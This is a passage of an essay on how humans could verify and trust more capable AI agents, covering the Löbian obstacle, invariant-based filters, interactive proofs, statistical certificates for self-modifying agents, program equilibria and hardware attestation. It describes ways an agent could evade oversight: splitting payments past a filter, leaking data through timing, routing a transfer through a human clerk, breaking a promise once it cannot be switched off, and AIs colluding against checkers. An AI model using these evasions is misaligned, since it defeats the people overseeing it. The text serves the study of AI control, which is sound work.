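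(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99,

which means that p can be no more than about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary judgement hardly ever justifies that much confidence. But a proof may not justify it either, because the agent could have described its own design wrongly or be running on faulty hardware, and the risk of either is probably much greater than one in a hundred billion.

An agent could also avoid modifying part of itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *seeking collaborators* asks how much the Löbian obstacle would matter if the learning algorithm had a "fixed meta level" and the AI it produced could still become very powerful. Such an AI might never need to approve a change to its learning procedure, but it would be unable to improve that procedure.

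The objection seems right about Löb's theorem, which stops agents that insist on proving their actions safe. But an agent that gives up proof still has to judge the results of thinking that hasn't happened yet. The theorem of Demski and colleagues assumes that the agent can already do this, an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax.

### When a human has to trust the agent

Demski and colleagues mean their definition of trust to apply to people as well. People trust an AI in this sense if they build it according to some proposal and then have no reason to wish it were different.

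The Löbian obstacle is less of a problem for human mathematicians than for a parent AI, because they are not confined to the AI's theory. They accept Peano arithmetic because they understand its axioms and find them true. If they can establish that an AI takes an action only after proving in Peano arithmetic that the action meets some stated condition, they can conclude that its actions meet that condition. A parent AI confined to Peano arithmetic can't draw that conclusion.

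The theorem about Monday and Tuesday is harder to transfer. The agent's earlier and later selves have the same goal and start from the same beliefs, whereas people and an AI may want different things. Let u measure what people value and v what the AI values. For people to be content to leave a decision to the AI, they need

E(u | the AI does what it expects to maximise v) ≥ E(u | the AI does a)

for every action a that they could impose, where E is now the people's expectation. If u and v are the same and the AI is better informed, this will usually hold. If they differ, knowing the AI's decision rule may be a reason to distrust it. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 100 to people and 50 to the AI, while breaking it is worth nothing to people and 60 to the AI. The AI will break it, and people who know the rule should force it to keep the agreement if they can. Such an AI may still trust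 itself completely and have no wish to change its goal as it becomes more capable.

People would also have to know the agent's decision rule. In principle, they can learn it from the complete code without learning any of the agent's actions. But a trained network may not follow any rule as simple as UDT 1.0, and if it does, people would have to find that rule in its weights.

The AI in the bargain has a similar problem. It makes a promise now that a far more capable successor will have to keep. Even if the AI is sincere, it can't work out in detail what that successor will do, so it doesn't know whether the promise will be kept unless it has some more abstract reason to think its successors will honour the agreement.

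## Guarantees a weaker reader can still check

An *abstract guarantee* is a claim that covers everything an agent might do and that someone can establish without predicting what the agent will do. Some are easy to check even for programs nobody can predict, because they follow from what a single step can change.

The Fredkin gate is a small example. It is a circuit component with three inputs and three outputs, each 0 or 1. The first input, c, passes through unchanged. If c is 0, the other two inputs, a and b, also pass through unchanged. If c is 1, they swap places.

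| Inputs (c, a, b) | Outputs | Ones in | Ones out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

In every row, the output has as many ones as the input, because the gate only moves values between wires. A circuit made by connecting these gates output to input, without splitting or cutting any wire, also preserves the number of ones.

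These circuits can still compute anything that ordinary circuits can. With b fixed at 0, the third output is 1 only if c and a are both 1, so the gate computes "and". With a fixed at 0 and b at 1, the third output is the opposite of c and the second is a copy of c. "And", "not" and copying are enough to build any circuit. Circuits of Fredkin gates can therefore be as hard to predict as any others, but anyone who feeds 300 ones into a billion-gate circuit can be certain that exactly 300 will come out.

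You can't tell much about any particular wire from the total. The total includes the fixed ones the builder supplied, and the outputs include leftovers from intermediate steps. Someone who cares about the answer on one wire needs a different guarantee.

### Properties that every step preserves

The number of ones is an *invariant*, a property that every step of a program preserves. To prove that a property always holds, a reader has to check that it holds at the start and that no kind of step can break it. The work depends on how many kinds of step the program has, not on how long it runs.

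Some true properties don't pass this check as they stand. Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and y = 1, and at each step adds y to x and then adds 2 to y. Then x is never negative. But knowing only that x isn't negative now doesn't show that it will stay that way, because if y were −5, the next step could take x below zero. The reader has to prove the stronger claim that neither x nor y is ever negative. This holds at the start, and each step preserves it, since adding numbers that aren't negative never gives a negative result.

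The stronger property is quick to check, but someone has to think of it first. Finding it can be very difficult in a large program, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method that always succeeds when the program is safe.

### Limits on what an agent can do

A reader can also run an agent inside a simple outer program and prove things about the outer program. If the outer program stops the agent after a million steps, the reader knows the agent will stop without having to analyse it. Similarly, the reader knows the agent's memory use is limited if the outer program gives it a fixed amount and never allocates more.

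A reader can learn a lot from a limit on an agent's output. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If its computer's only outgoing channel carries one megabyte a day, sending out a full copy would take 14,000 days, or about 38 years. Even if the agent could compress its weights to a quarter of their size, sending them would take more than nine years.

Such a limit has to cover every way of sending information. Suppose an agent knows a secret 256-bit key and can send one ten-bit message. There are 1,024 possible messages, so seeing one can improve an outsider's chance of guessing the key by a factor of at most 1,024, from one in 2²⁵⁶ to one in 2²⁴⁶. But if the agent can also choose which of 1,024 seconds to answer in, the timing carries another ten bits. The outer program should therefore send every answer at a fixed time.

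Limiting the amount of output doesn't restrict its meaning. An agent asked whether a bridge is safe can lie with a single bit by answering "yes".

The outer program can also inspect each action and pass on only those that meet a stated test, like the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed. A filter that looks at one action at a time is easy to get round. If it blocks payments above $1,000, an agent can make a hundred payments of $900. A better filter keeps a running total s, which starts at 0. It allows a payment of x dollars only if

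x ≥ 0 and s + x ≤ 1,000,

and then adds x to s. The invariant is that s never exceeds 1,000, and a reader can prove it without knowing anything about how the agent decides what to pay. The condition x ≥ 0 is easy to forget. Without it, the agent could enter a payment of −$5,000, which might move no money but would lower the recorded total.

*Containment Verification* (2026) develops this approach for AI agents by proving properties of the layer between an AI model and the outside world. The method covers any property expressible in terms of action types, their arguments and the system's state. It doesn't cover truthfulness or manipulation, because those depend on what the AI model's words mean. The proofs are about a mathematical model of the layer, so the guarantee applies to the running software only if the software matches that mathematical model.

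*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring agents as they run was the most mature kind of verification and the only one used in real products. Monitoring provides guarantees about only the next step or the next few. In one study, a monitor blocked most of the individually unsafe actions of agents that handled transactions, but the agents still didn't reliably complete their tasks safely.

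### Simpler descriptions of complicated systems

A reader may be able to prove something about an unpredictable system by ignoring most of its detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this with all 256 of Wolfram's cellular automata. Their method, which replaces each block of N cells with a single cell, is called *coarse-graining*. If f is one step of the original automaton, g is one step of the simpler one, and P is the rule that summarises each block, they required

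P(f applied N times to x) = g(P(x))

for every starting row x. In other words, running the original for N steps and then summarising it has to give the same result as summarising it first and running the simpler automaton for one step.

Under Rule 146, a dead cell comes to life if exactly one of its neighbours is live, and a live cell survives only if both neighbours are live. The resulting pattern looks random. In one of their examples, Israeli and Goldenfeld summarised each block of three cells in this pattern as live if all three were live and as dead otherwise. The summary follows Rule 128, under which a cell is live only if it and both its neighbours were live at the step before.

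This works because three live cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier. If the middle cell had been dead, exactly one of its neighbours must have been live, but that neighbour would then have died because it was next to a dead cell. So the middle cell was live, and it survived only because both its neighbours were live. They survived too, so the cells beyond them must also have been live. By the same reasoning, the five came from seven, and the seven from nine. A block of three is therefore all live exactly when that block and the blocks on either side were all live three steps earlier, which is Rule 128.

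So if the longest unbroken run of live cells in the original pattern's starting row has 1,001 cells, there will never be three live cells in a row from step 500 onwards. A reader can be sure of this without being able to predict which cells will be live at step 500.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 automata. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of summarising a block as live or dead. A second method merged two block patterns into one, then made any further mergers needed for consistency. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or live and dead swapped. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so failing to find a coarse-graining doesn't mean that a rule is complex.

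In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect they failed on the 16 rules because they lacked computing power. The number of possible summaries grows from about 65,000 for blocks of four cells to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, found a way to rule out most of these summaries without trying each one. They searched for every case in which one of the 256 rules simplifies to another, using blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for the 16 rules, and left open whether those rules have any.

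The summaries leave out some details that have no lasting effect on the original automaton and others that do. For Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of 12 cells and removed 1,131 of the 4,096 block patterns without losing anything that mattered to its long-term behaviour. In Rule 146, however, the lost details do matter. Changing one cell can alter the pattern over an ever wider area without changing the summary, which is reliable because it leaves out the cells that nobody can predict.

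A summary can also leave out too much. Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified Rule 110 to Rule 0, which kills every cell in one step, by marking a block of five cells as live only if it reads 01010. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so it can appear only in the starting row. A reader can confirm this by trying all 128 possible rows of seven cells, since the next state of the middle five depends only on those seven. This guarantee covers every later step of every computation Rule 110 can perform, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about what any of those computations will produce. Israeli and Goldenfeld count Rule 110 as irreducible because it is universal, though its irreducibility remains unproven under Zwirn's stricter definition.

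To use this method on an agent, a reader would need a summary that keeps the fact they care about, such as whether the agent honours an agreement, and drops most of the rest. For the automata, finding a summary took most of the effort. Checking the summary for Rule 146 requires going through only 512 rows of nine cells.

### Letting the agent do the hard part

A weaker reader can ask the agent for an argument that is hard to find but easy to check. The agent may be dishonest, so the check must reject false claims as well as confirm true ones.

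The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a check for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. A matrix is a square or rectangular table of numbers. Suppose the agent says that multiplying two n × n matrices A and B gives the matrix C. The usual method of multiplying them takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test goes like this:

1. Pick a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
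2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject the claim if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only n² multiplications, so each round takes about 3n². If C is correct, the two results always agree.

If C is wrong, let D = AB − C. At least one entry of D isn't zero. Call it d, and suppose it stands in row i and column j. Row i of D multiplied by r gives

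d · rⱼ + (a sum that doesn't involve rⱼ).

Whatever the other random entries are, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this number by d, so it can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong answer therefore gets through a round with probability at most ½. After 20 rounds with fresh random columns, the probability is at most

(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the agent gives the last number as 51. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the reader misses the error. With r = (1, 1), the first gives (41, 93) and the second gives (41, 94), so the reader catches the error.

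When n is 10,000, direct multiplication takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds take about 6 billion, roughly 170 times fewer. The reader must choose r after receiving C, because an agent that knew r in advance could make up a wrong C that passes.

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so the test could help a reader who has an agent's weights but very little hardware. The agent would run its own code on a given input and hand over the intermediate results, and the reader would test the multiplications and do the simpler steps directly. This saves little computation for a single word, because each layer then multiplies a matrix by one column, which is no harder to do than to check. The reader saves much more by checking thousands of words together. Computers round their results, so the test would need to allow for small differences. This doesn't conflict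 with irreducibility, because the agent still does the full computation, but it lets a reader who couldn't have computed the action be sure what the code outputs on that input.

A *certificate* is extra data that makes a claim easy to check. The factors 7 and 11 are a certificate that 77 isn't prime, and factors can serve the same purpose for a number with hundreds of digits. A single input on which a program does harm can be a certificate that the program is unsafe. It is harder to certify that a program is safe on all 2⁸⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 characters, because there are too many to check one by one.

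An invariant can serve as a certificate for this kind of claim. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1997, an untrusted programmer supplies a program with a proof that it obeys the user's safety rules, and the user runs a simple proof checker. However difficult the proof is, the agent can write it, as long as the agent can't tamper with the checker. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code while trying to prove theorems. A fixed program rechecks every proof, regardless of what the agents report about their success, and reverts or rejects any changes to the checker's files.

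Certificates can't cover every safe program. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives one version of this limit, which holds no matter how much computing power the verifier has.

### Questions the agent can't prepare for

Sometimes a reader can learn more by asking questions than by reading a proof. Suppose an agent tells a colour-blind reader that one of two balls is red and the other green, but they look identical to the reader. The reader holds one in each hand, hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the agent whether they were swapped. If the agent can't tell the balls apart, it has a one in two chance of being right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

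This is an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier asks a powerful prover random questions. A more useful one, the *sum-check protocol*, lets the verifier confirm a claim about every possible input without trying each one. The agent uses it to prove that the number of inputs on which a program breaks a rule is zero.

Take a program with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, that breaks the rule only when both are 1. The formula g(x, y) = xy is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the count is

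g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 1.

Suppose the agent falsely claims that it is 0. Both sides do their arithmetic modulo 101, as in the time-lock puzzle.

1. The reader asks for a formula for g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The true answer is X, but its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. The agent therefore has to send a false formula whose values add up to 0, such as the constant 0.
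2. The reader picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and puts it in for X. The agent is now committed to saying that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 0. The true value is 5.
3. The reader asks for a formula for g(5, Y). The true one is 5Y, but the agent again has to send a false one, such as 0.
4. The reader picks another random number, say 8, and works out g(5, 8) = 40 directly. The agent's formula gives 0, so the reader rejects the claim.

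The formulas at each stage are straight lines, and two different lines meet at no more than one point. The agent's lie goes undetected only if one of the random numbers lands on such a point, which has a probability of at most 2/101. Replacing 101 with a much larger prime makes the risk negligible. With 800 inputs, each 0 or 1, there would be 800 rounds instead of 2⁸⁰⁰ checks.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can settle every question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. These questions include who can force a win in many board games, if the number of moves grows only moderately with the size of the board. A weak player could therefore become almost certain that White can force a win, even if the weak player can't find the winning moves.

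The verifier has little work to do, but the prover may have a lot. In the sum-check protocol with 800 inputs, the agent may have to add up 2⁸⁰⁰ terms unless the formula has some helpful structure. No superintelligence could do that term by term. Other protocols require much less work from the prover, but they prove only that a particular computation was correct.

A prover can also compress such a proof into one short certificate that a reader can check without exchanging messages with the prover. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach one to some or all of the actions they propose, to show that the action passes an agreed test. Unlike proof-carrying code, this doesn't require anyone to look inside the agent. But short certificates usually depend on cryptographic assumptions about what the prover can't compute. The interactive proofs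 above work even against a prover with unlimited computing power, which is a reason to prefer them when dealing with a superintelligence.

### What the proof is about

The two-ball test proves that the agent can tell the balls apart, but not that they differ in colour, since the agent might have noticed a scratch. All these methods have the same limitation, because they establish the property somebody wrote down, which may not be the one people had in mind.

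*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the term *guaranteed safe AI* for systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks its rules. The guarantee depends on a world model, which describes how the agent's surroundings respond to it; a safety specification, which states what counts as acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the agent meets the specification in the world model.

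Suppose the specification is that no money leaves an account without the owner's consent. In the world model, money moves only through the bank's payment software, and the verifier proves that the agent never uses that software without consent. The agent then emails a bank clerk, who makes the transfer without asking the owner. The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out this transfer because the world model omits the clerk.

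Supporters can point to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which says that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. For example, one could assume that the clerk might do anything requested by email. A guarantee proved under that assumption would also hold for real clerks, who are harder to persuade. But to get the guarantee, the agent would probably have to stop emailing clerks. Under similarly cautious assumptions about everyone who might read the agent's words, very few useful agents that talk to people would qualify for a guarantee.

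How serious this is depends on the task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a world model with only enough detail for the specification and the intended use. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) says the problem is easier when a stable formal interface limits which part of the world matters. If an agent's task is to write mathematical proofs, the rules of the formal system are the entire relevant world. Engineers can prove a great deal about a computer chip's design, but the proofs apply to the manufactured chip only as far as the design represents it accurately. If an AI learns a world model from data, someone still has to test that model against reality.

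Errors in the model are also more dangerous when the agent is clever. If the agent wants something that a proven restriction forbids, it has a reason to look for whatever the model left out, and may find it before the people who wrote the model do.

Writing the specification is no easier. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, automatic translations of plain-language requirements into formal ones usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. *Containment Verification* describes a specification that could pass every check and still leave the running system unmonitored. A weaker reader can have the agent write the proof and a small program check it, but somebody still has to read the proved statement and decide whether it is the one they wanted. "Does not harm" has no agreed formal definition, so nobody can yet state the theorem that people relying on the agent would most like to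 have.

The largest verification successes are also small compared with an AI system. The operating-system kernel seL4, which researchers verified in 2009, had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Papers on AI safety in 2026 still cite seL4 as a standard example, along with CompCert, a verified program that translates C into machine instructions. Both programs came with a precise account of what each part was for, which a trained network with 7 billion weights lacks.

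*AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects verification to take much less work with AI coding agents, which could make it practical for many more components. Its examples are mostly parts of the infrastructure around the neural network, such as the software that keeps an agent within approved systems or controls which files a process can read. Proofs about these parts would be useful even if nobody could prove anything about the network itself, though, as the agenda notes, they can't remove every risk.

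### Certificates for agents that change themselves

An agent that rewrites itself may invalidate a guarantee about its earlier version. The *Gödel machine*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from messy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes testing each change against the current version and adopting it only if the statistical evidence is strong enough.

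The difficulty is that an agent that tries enough changes will eventually find a useless one that looks good by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore fix a total risk δ and divide it among the tests. One way is to allow test number k an error probability of

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

If the kth test is allowed an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), these probabilities add up to less than δ however many tests there are. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel, and the total for K tests is δ(1 − 1/(K + 1)). The probability of ever adopting a change that doesn't improve the measured score is then at most δ, provided each test is valid.

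If δ is 5%, the first test can have an error probability of 2.5%, but the hundredth only about one in 200,000. Later changes therefore need more evidence. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 240,000 paired trials are enough to give the first test a 90% chance of recognising an improvement of one percentage point. For the hundredth test, the figure is about 500,000. In 2,000 simulated runs that instead adopted changes after a quick screening, 76.5% adopted at least one that didn't help.

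*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (July 2026), from a group at JPMorgan Chase, builds this kind of test into a larger system called SEA. Its language model stays fixed, while the instructions and tools around it can change. Each round produces a "certificate", a record of the decision, the evidence and how much of the total risk the system has used up. Someone can audit these records later, but they don't prove that the agent is safe. According to the paper, the statistical methods it combines are sound separately, but it leaves open whether the combination is safe when the agent generates the data used to judge it.

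The experiments don't settle the question either. On 52 programming tasks, the full system with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 34, compared with 29 when its algorithms were off. But the test for changes to the agent's own set-up was too slow to include in that run. When the researchers ran that test alone, it accepted no changes, and the unchanged system solved 36 tasks. The same configuration therefore solved 29 tasks in one run and 36 in another, a bigger difference than the five-task improvement the paper credits to the algorithms. Another of SEA's checks was useful, because it rejected a repair that looked obvious but fixed none of 34 recorded failures.

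Strict tests can also block good changes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of adopted changes that do unacceptable damage, rather than the chance of adopting any such change. In their experiments with question-answering and programming tasks, 45.59% of the changes adopted by a simple rule made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% under their rule. The guarantee assumes a limit on how much reusing the same test tasks can inflate a change's score. Limiting the share suits an agent that makes many small, reversible changes, but it protects the people in the bargain poorly, because an agent could meet a limit of 5% while adopting one change that makes it break its promise.

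All these guarantees concern a particular score on a particular range of tasks, so writing down the right property remains a problem. They also require a part of the system that the agent can't change. Wu and colleagues place the tests, the data and the record of used-up risk in a protected layer, and require a separate justification for any change to it. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, since the agent never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. But the AI in the bargain would eventually be far more capable than the people who built the layer, and it might control the computers that run the layer. A proof that the AI can't alter the layer would have to cover those computers and everyone who has access to them.

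## Agreements between agents that read each other's code

People bargaining with an AI want to check its promise before they rely on it. Game theorists have studied a simpler case, in which two computer programs read each other's code and then decide whether to cooperate. Disclosing code in this case can make an agreement possible even when each side would gain by cheating.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

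| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the players meet only once and have no reputation to protect, both will defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

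Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player submit a program that makes the choice. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other as a text file. Suppose both players submit a program with this rule:

*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Since neither player can gain by switching, the two programs form a *program equilibrium*.

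Tennenholtz also proves that programs like this can support any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could if everyone else tried to punish them. Some of these outcomes are very unfair. Suppose the agreed program has player 2 always cooperate, while player 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate or defect. Player 1 gets 2.5 on average and player 2 gets 1, the same as if both had defected. But player 2 can't do better by submitting a different program, because player 1's program would then defect.

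The rule is also fragile. Adding a comment to one program doesn't change how it runs, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. The same happens if one player writes the rule in a different programming language. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which studies programs that run their opponents' code instead of comparing texts.

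Two programs that run each other and copy the result will never finish. One remedy is for each to cooperate outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise run the other and copy its move. The chain of simulations then ends after 100 levels on average, but each program will cooperate 1% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

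When two FairBots meet, it looks as if each will wait for proof that the other cooperates, find none and defect. Critch reports that all the mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question, dozens of them, got it wrong at first, as he did himself. The two FairBots in fact cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. With □ again meaning "there is a proof of", the argument goes like this:

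1. By FairBot's rule, □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So □(A and B) → (A and B), and Peano arithmetic can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves "A and B".

Both proofs therefore exist, so both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem, which stopped a parent AI from approving its successor, makes cooperation possible here. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use different proof systems if those proof systems have enough in common.

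If its proof system is sound, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate. A sound proof system proves only true statements. Barasz and colleagues call a program that has this property *unexploitable*.

### Limiting the search

FairBot can't be run as described, because its search never ends when no proof exists. Critch's version searches only proofs shorter than k characters and defects if it finds none. He proves a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two of these programs cooperate when k is large enough. The two programs can differ, as long as each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and searches far enough to allow for the length of the other's code.

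The search is now finite but still enormous. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ possible texts of 100 symbols. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what such programs do instead of running them. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results, so nobody has to trust the language models that wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code.

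One of these theorems concerns CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the argument above with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. When CupodBot meets the bounded FairBot, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects. The same swap turns each program into the other and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

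In another case, nobody knows what the bounded FairBot will do. Its opponent cooperates with every program except CupodBot, so it will cooperate with FairBot. But the opponent cooperates only after its own search for a proof has failed, and FairBot has to prove within its length limit that this will happen. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that FairBot succeeds would settle an open problem in logic about the lengths of proofs.

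The bounded FairBot is unexploitable for any proof-length limit k and against any opponent, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate. A reader who trusts the proof system can check this without predicting FairBot's choice against any particular opponent.

### When one party is human

FairBot's guarantee protects only the player who submits FairBot. FairBot may defect against someone who cooperates, as it does against CupodBot. This matters for people, because an AI with FairBot's rule would cooperate with them only after proving that they would cooperate. People aren't short programs, and they have no code to give the AI. Critch calls access to each other's code "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems".

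People could offer the AI something else to read, such as a simple program that controls the release of computing power the AI wants. They could also sign a contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, because each party commits to honouring the contract only if the other does. But people can break contracts and governments can change the law, so a contract isn't proof of what people will do.

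In the bargain with the young AI, people act first by leaving it switched on. The AI can see what they did, so it doesn't need to prove anything about them. But people must know what the AI will do later, which is the harder task, and they are less able than the AI to predict an agent from its code.

People could adopt FairBot's rule and accept the deal only if they have a proof that the AI will keep its promise. They can't run a long proof search, but the AI could supply the proof as a certificate for a small program to check. If the checker were sound and the proved statement meant what they thought it meant, the AI couldn't cheat them. But nobody can currently prove such a statement about a large trained network, so people following this rule would refuse every offer.

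Being more trusting wouldn't help. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and correct it with another program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it exploits unconditional cooperators. An AI with PrudentBot's rule would cheat people who were going to cooperate regardless of its code.

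Players might also understand only part of each other's code. Suppose that, for any program a player could submit, there is another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if this holds for both players, reading code makes no new agreements possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both programs were going to cooperate, either player could swap in a lookalike that defects. The opponent would still cooperate, and the player would get 3 instead of 2. The only stable outcome is therefore for both to defect.

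This supports MIRI's objection to the bargain. If people can't tell an AI that will keep its promise from one that won't, the AI loses nothing by planning to break it. Testing helps only if the AI can't distinguish the tests from the real decision.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated cases between full transparency and none, using eight simple programs. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the available information removes. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. Full cooperation became stable at a transparency of 14% when the programs required 50% confidence, at 48% when they required 80%, and only at 100% when they required certainty. These figures depend on the choice of programs and on how the researchers generated the information, so they are weak evidence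 of how much people would need to know about an AI.

Duclaux and colleagues see this kind of cooperation mainly as a danger. Developers sometimes use one AI to check another, and if the two can read each other well, they may collude against the people relying on the check. AI systems could then make agreements that people can neither join nor verify.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can judge programs too complicated for these proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they replaced every name with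 a random string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. But all these programs are far simpler than the models reading them, whereas a superintelligence would be far too complex for its human readers to follow.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs per run and could read the opponent's previous program before writing each one after the first. The first programs relied most on reading the opponent's code, and later ones relied more on the history of play. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either agents told to cooperate or agents told to deceive could take over. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their own score always won out, so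 being able to read each other's code didn't guarantee cooperation.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a game in which players write their strategies in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. A language model works out what the dictator's strategy implies. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared only with players that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last.

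Glass designed the game for very unequal parties, such as a spacefaring species that meets a less advanced one. But every strategy in the tournament also takes a turn as the recipient, so a greedy dictator loses out later. A superintelligence that never expected to be the weaker party would have no such reason to share. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests other ways of getting language models to cooperate, similarly notes that repeating a game leads rational players to cooperate only if they don't know when it will end. The AI in the bargain might know that people can't punish it once they can no longer switch it off.

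A language model's judgment about a program also lacks the guarantee that a proof provides. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of other players' code, but a program that cooperates based on an approximate reading can be exploited when the reading is wrong. Proofs aren't a practical alternative for most programs, since Glass considers it hopeless to verify a general program that an opponent wrote to deceive. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

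### Is this the code that runs?

Tennenholtz's shared computer runs exactly the programs that the players submitted. Without such a computer, an AI could hand over one file and run another. People can detect this with a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. In practice, nobody can find a different file with the same fingerprint. Trusted hardware calculates the hash of the file it loads and signs the result with a secret key. People then compare that hash with the hash of the file they received.

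*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes hardware that signs a hash of a model's weights and ties each output to that model and its input. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that checks the weights and configuration against fixed hashes before the model starts. Users of that system still have to trust the service to check the graphics processors. Anyone who extracted the hardware's secret key could sign the hash of a file the computer never loaded.

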